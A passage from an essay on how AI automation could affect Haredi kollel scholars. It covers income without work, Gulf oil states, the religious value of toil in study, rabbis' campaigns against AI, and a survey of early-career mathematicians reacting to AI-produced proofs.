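A wife who supports her husband's study might lose something too, because she would no longer share in it by paying for it. Many working Haredi women are teachers, and some would probably keep teaching because they like it or because the community's children need teachers.

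If every family became richer by the same amount, families would still bid for gifted grooms, and some of the gain would go into higher offers.

Taxpayers would have less to resent, but the dispute over the draft would continue.

The wages may also disappear before machines provide any income. Haredi women who train as software engineers are entering a field where beginners are struggling to find work. *Will AI block haredim from entering the high tech world?* (Deutsch Ram, 2026) cites figures showing that only about 360 of roughly 6,500 computer science graduates from 2024 found research and development jobs in Israel. It also cites a Stanford study of American workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment since late 2022 has fallen by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. The Stanford researchers do not attribute the whole difference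 to AI.

The employment rate of Haredi men, which had barely changed in ten years, rose to 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026, though part of the rise may come from a change in how the statistics office measures employment. Deutsch Ram, an executive at a credit company, worries that the state is training these men for the junior programming and office jobs that AI is reducing. Their families could then lose those wages before income from automation replaced them.

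### Who should stop working first

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, model what an orderly end to paid work might look like. They imagine a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally, gives everyone the same income, and decides who works. As machines produce more, the planner releases people from work, beginning with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. These people value their free time as much as anyone else does, and society loses little when they stop working.

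The same reasoning applies to one person's choice. Let *T* be the monthly income a person receives without working, *c*₀ the amount needed to survive, and *w* the pay for working every available hour. In the simplest version, the person values money beyond survival and free time equally, and each additional unit of either is worth less than the one before (both follow a logarithm). It then makes sense to do some work only if

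*w* > *T* − *c*₀.

In an invented example, survival costs 3,000 shekels a month. A person who receives 5,000 from machines would take some work if full-time pay were above 2,000. A person who receives 13,000 would do so only if full-time pay were above 10,000. The example shows how a rising machine income would lead people to stop working even if wages never fell.

Some people would keep working at any level of income. In Korinek and Juelfs' model, the planner never takes work away from a person who enjoys the first hour of it more than the hour of leisure it replaces, even if the work produces nothing. A scholar who loves studying the Talmud is already in this position, but his wife may not be if she took her job for the money.

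The order in which the planner releases people from work could bring back the resentment that machine income was supposed to end. Haredi men earn less on average than other Jewish men, so the planner would release many of them early. More productive Israelis would keep working for the same income, leaving them worse off than those who had stopped. The model doesn't include resentment at working while others rest, which many Israelis feel strongly.

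Korinek and Juelfs also consider whether people should have to do something useful in return for a basic income. They think such a condition makes sense only if the activity benefits others, or if people underestimate how much it benefits them. A kollel stipend has such a condition, since the man must study to receive it, and Haredi leaders say that his study protects the whole people. Most other Israelis disagree. Korinek and Juelfs expect disputes like this because people differ widely over how work benefits society. In the long run, they prefer a payment without conditions. The scholar could live on such a payment, but it would not be a sign that the state valued his study.

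One proposal is that governments should describe the end of work as a retirement humanity has earned, since retired people are usually content and unemployed people are not. That description would not suit the members of a kollel, who believe that studying is their duty.

### Who would control the income

A kollel family now has several sources of support, so if the state cuts a stipend, the wife's wage, parents and charities can make up some of the loss. A family that lived entirely on a payment from machines would have nothing to fall back on unless it owned property, and few families own enough. Korinek and Juelfs note that the median American family's net worth equals only about two years of its income.

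Governments have had practical reasons to look after their people since the Industrial Revolution. A state that wanted a strong economy and army needed healthy, educated workers and soldiers, who could strike or refuse to fight if it treated them badly. Some people who write about AI fear that these reasons will vanish when machines do the work and the fighting. A government might still pay everyone out of principle or habit, but it could gain an advantage over rival states by spending the money on more machines.

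Haredi scholars are partial evidence against this fear. They pay little tax and mostly do not serve in the army, yet Israeli governments have supported them for decades because their parties' votes decide coalitions. So a group can have power without producing anything the state needs. But elections constrain governments partly because soldiers, officials and taxpayers would resist a government that ignored the results. If machines replaced those people, seven seats in parliament might give a group much less power.

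Scholars would be safer owning a share of the machines than receiving a payment. Korinek and Juelfs describe a proposal by Sam Altman under which large companies would give shares to a public fund that paid every citizen each year. Such a fund would free scholars from having to please a donor, as a college endowment does for its fellows, but the state could still seize it, as Henry VIII seized the abbeys' land.

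### Oil money in the Gulf

The nearest case is the oil-rich Arab states of the Gulf, where governments receive large revenues that depend little on their citizens' labor. They have shared much of this money through public jobs. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 percent. Foreigners do much of the other work, and in the Emirates and Qatar they far outnumber citizens. The comparison with machines is uncomfortable because these workers are people with needs and very few political rights.

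Citizens seem to like this arrangement. Across Arab countries, public employees report more happiness and satisfaction with life than private employees. Their jobs are secure, pay better and demand less, so the comparison does not show whether light public work is itself good for people. Better evidence comes from the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young American men conservation work during the Depression. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found the program lengthened participants' lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 percent. But those men had been poor and unemployed, and many went on to ordinary jobs.

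Youth unemployment in the Gulf has long been high, partly because many young citizens would rather wait for a government post than take a private job. This suggests that citizens of a rich state may still want a job if it is a good one. But a young person who waits for years misses the experience that private work would have given, much like a kollel student who reaches 30 without ever having held a job.

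Political scientists call these countries rentier states. The ruler provides jobs, cheap fuel and low taxes, and citizens accept little say in government. This bargain came under strain after the oil price fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016. Governments tried to move citizens into private work, but many would not accept the lower pay and some lacked the skills. People protested when governments cut subsidies on necessities. Chan and colleagues report that the authorities often responded by further limiting public life and increasing repression. Some citizens won concessions. Saudi Arabia cut allowances for its public employees in September 2016 and restored them the following April.

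The Gulf rulers have therefore looked after citizens whose labor they hardly needed, which counts against the fear that such people will get nothing. But those citizens could not vote the rulers out when the terms got worse, whereas Haredi parties could bargain over cuts to the yeshivas. Norway also has large oil revenues, but it was a democracy with a strong tax system before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work. A country's political system when the income arrives probably matters more than the income's source.

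### Why study should be hard

A secure income would leave the scholar's day much as it is now, but a machine that understood the Talmud better than he did would raise the question of why he should spend the day studying it.

Orthodox Jews have an old answer, which they call *ameilut*, or toil. It comes from Leviticus, where God promises blessings "if you follow My laws." The Sifra, an early rabbinic commentary, takes the phrase to mean toiling in Torah. Rashi, the eleventh-century scholar whose commentary most students learn first, explains that the verse goes on to mention keeping the commandments, so following the laws must mean something else, namely the labor of study. On this reading, God asks for effort, whether or not the student reaches the right answer.

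Hayyim of Volozhin, who founded the yeshiva that later Lithuanian yeshivas copied, told a well-known story about his teacher, the Vilna Gaon, the leading Lithuanian scholar of the eighteenth century. Angels offered to reveal secrets of the Torah to the Gaon, and he refused because he wanted only what he could learn by his own effort. An AI system that answers at once would give scholars much the same thing the angels offered.

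Not every traditional source supports toil for its own sake. Hollander, in *Ameilut in the Age of AI*, cites Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century rabbi who disapproved of rich students using a revolving bookstand to avoid getting up, because he thought a man who has to fetch a book will remember what he looked up. Isserlein defended toil for its results, and his argument fails if a machine can do the remembering. The Gaon's refusal of the angels' method does not depend on how it would have affected his memory.

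Hollander, a Jewish educator, wants to keep the value of toil without rejecting AI. He suggests three kinds of effort that would remain even if information were instantly available. First, people could study with their bodies, by walking to the shelves, reading aloud and sitting with others. Second, they could search the text honestly for something of themselves, an idea he takes from Joseph Soloveitchik, an influential American Orthodox rabbi. Soloveitchik drew on a Talmudic legend that an angel teaches every child the Torah in the womb and the child forgets it at birth, so people who study are recovering something of their own. Third, they could try to produce a *hiddush*, a new insight, because each person's insight is unique.

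The last suggestion is the weakest. Hollander says that no objective standard makes a machine's ideas better than a person's. That may be true of poetry, but when a student claims to have resolved a contradiction between two passages, his partner can usually tell whether the resolution works, and an AI system may already have found a better one. The student can still say that he found his own, but then finding it himself matters more than whether it is new.

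Machines that could study would weaken some defences of the kollel more than others. Salanter and Melamed justified stipends as a way to train rabbis and teachers, and that need would shrink if machines could rule on Jewish law and teach it. The belief that God commands every man to study would be unaffected, because a machine cannot toil or fulfil the duty for him. Rabbis may keep their posts anyway, because few communities would prefer a human as firmly as the Haredim. Korinek and Juelfs include priests and judges among "nostalgic jobs," which survive because people want a human to do them, but they warn that such jobs last only if clients can tell the difference and still prefer the human.

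### The rabbis' campaign against AI

Haredi leaders have organized against AI as well as relying on the principle of toil to keep students away from it. In January 2026 a group of rabbis, including elders of four Hasidic dynasties, met in Lakewood, New Jersey. According to *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026), they planned a communal fast against the technology and discussed how to remove it from schools and homes. Haredim have no central authority, so the rabbis could not bind others. Some groups mocked the idea of a ban and said that AI had permissible uses.

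The Forward's *The one Jewish value everyone should hold dear* quotes a Haredi leader who objected that people could now get a talk on the Torah for the Sabbath table at the push of a button. "It's not just end result," he said. "It's the process." He wanted them to open the book and find a question and an answer.

Many Haredim object to AI for a simpler reason. They see it, like the internet, as a way for pornography and other forbidden material to reach the home. In May the Satmar Rebbe, who leads one of the largest Hasidic groups, warned in an emergency broadcast that even phones meant to be free of the internet could now reach such material. He listed married yeshiva students among the victims and told his followers to avoid phones with preinstalled AI applications.

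The two objections lead to different rules. A filtered system that knew only religious texts would meet the Rebbe's concern, but it would make the problem of toil worse because students could respectably use it all day. In either case, a ban may be hard to maintain. Louis Keene, a reporter at the Forward, told Byron that a strict rule achieves nothing if nobody follows it. Hasidim argued fiercely about the internet a decade ago, and some now have large followings on TikTok.

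Secular critics make some of the same arguments. The anthropologist Ayala Fader compared the rabbis' objections to those in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, a newspaper for American academics. The Forward's writer, who is not Haredi and loves the internet, thinks toil is a good rule for anyone and has applied it to writing and learning to cook.

### What young mathematicians told a survey

Mathematicians are a test case for how scholars without this belief react when machines do their work. Their profession rewards results, chiefly published proofs of new theorems, and during 2026 AI began to produce these faster than people could. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports the answers of 268 people to an online questionnaire. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest recently qualified researchers. They came from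 nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

The three organisers, who are at MIT, first questioned students in their own department, then opened a wider form from September 17 to October 8. On this form they asked whether people had thought of changing careers, how they used AI and whether they enjoyed it, how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and what they liked most about mathematics. They also asked whether people would still want the career if their main creative task became "proof digestion," which means helping others understand existing proofs.

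The survey's clearest result was that 69.9 percent of the 266 people who answered the question said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, adds that more than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research. More than half of those who used AI in their research did not enjoy it.

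Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as rigorous. They shared the form through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so nobody knows how many people saw it, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. If 1,000 people saw it, and those who didn't respond were all untroubled, the share with a lower chance of staying would be 19 percent instead of 70. Events since then have probably increased worry. Almost all the answers came before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, which no person had yet fully understood.

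The question about careers also mixes two fears. Someone may plan to leave because they expect universities to hire fewer mathematicians, or because the work no longer seems worth doing. In the written comments, one person expected administrators to spend money on AI instead of researchers, and another found it hard to go to seminars when nobody's individual work would matter for long.

Many of the comments show that mathematicians value the work of doing mathematics as well as the results. One had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited by the solutions, but missed the struggle, which had been fun and had led to deep understanding. Another compared an AI proof to a bridge between two peaks, which a person can cross safely without having climbed the valley walls, and so without knowing why the bridge had to stand there. A third had begun to let AI explain papers, found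 each one harder to read unaided, and concluded that "there's no point on being a mathematician if you can't do mathematics." Others were calm about using AI, including one who wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

Mathematics rewards the person who finishes first, so several people had become afraid to begin a long project, or to talk about it, in case someone gave the problem to an AI system and published the answer. One laboratory had agreed to work on a problem in the traditional way, but a visiting student who heard about it there privately sent the head of the laboratory a proof written by AI. Another person would have preferred never to use AI and would gladly have obeyed a rule limiting it, but the field had no such rule, and colleagues who used AI were getting ahead.

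A kollel scholar does not face this race, because his question is still worth studying after someone else has answered it. Generations of students work through the same page. His daily task is close to the proof digestion that the survey asked about.

Some mathematicians want their profession to move in this direction. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026), a professor at Haverford College, holds that mathematics is by definition something humans do. He argues that if truth were all that mattered, society should divide its money according to how much truth each person, machine or plank of wood could produce. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would use AI freely but judge people by their understanding. They want universities to hire less on the basis of published papers and more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. Yeshivas already judge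 students in much this way, and a student arguing face to face cannot have a machine do it for him.

The plan would not please everyone. One person surveyed expected a career of digesting machine proofs to be unpleasant, and others enjoyed AI because it let them finish more work.

### Could people without the faith value toil?

Secular people already do many hard things that a machine could do for them. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, and millions of people still play. One mathematician in the survey similarly said that calculators never stopped anyone who wanted to understand arithmetic from learning it.

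Chess, however, keeps its meaning partly because players treat computer help during a game as cheating. They can enforce that rule because nobody outside the game needs the result. Engineers and scientists need theorems, so mathematicians cannot reasonably refuse a correct proof just because a machine found it. Talmud study falls between the two, since a ruling on Jewish law has uses outside the study hall, but a man who studies for its own sake only needs to do the work himself.

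Religious belief gives people a firmer reason to keep studying than enjoyment does. After AI improved, the mathematicians could still work on their problems, but most of them felt less like doing it, because part of their pleasure had come from thinking that the answer was not yet available. A believer who finds study tedious, or learns that a machine can do it better, still has a reason to continue, because he believes God asked him for the effort.

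But belief does not seem to be enough either. The Lakewood rabbis called for a fast because they feared that students who had heard about toil all their lives would take the easy way. Students in the soft yeshivas share the belief and often still struggle. The kollel also relies on its timetable, study partners and approving neighbours, all of which can work without faith.

A secular group could copy these communities. It would need members who cared about the same subject, regular hours together, an agreed rule on when to use machines, and a way to honour members' effort even if an outsider with a better AI system could outdo them. A university department that hired by oral examination would come close. Such groups would probably attract people who already like difficult study, who are a minority even among Haredim. Secular members could also leave when they got bored without harming their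 marriages or friendships, so the group would have to be much more enjoyable than a kollel to keep them for decades.
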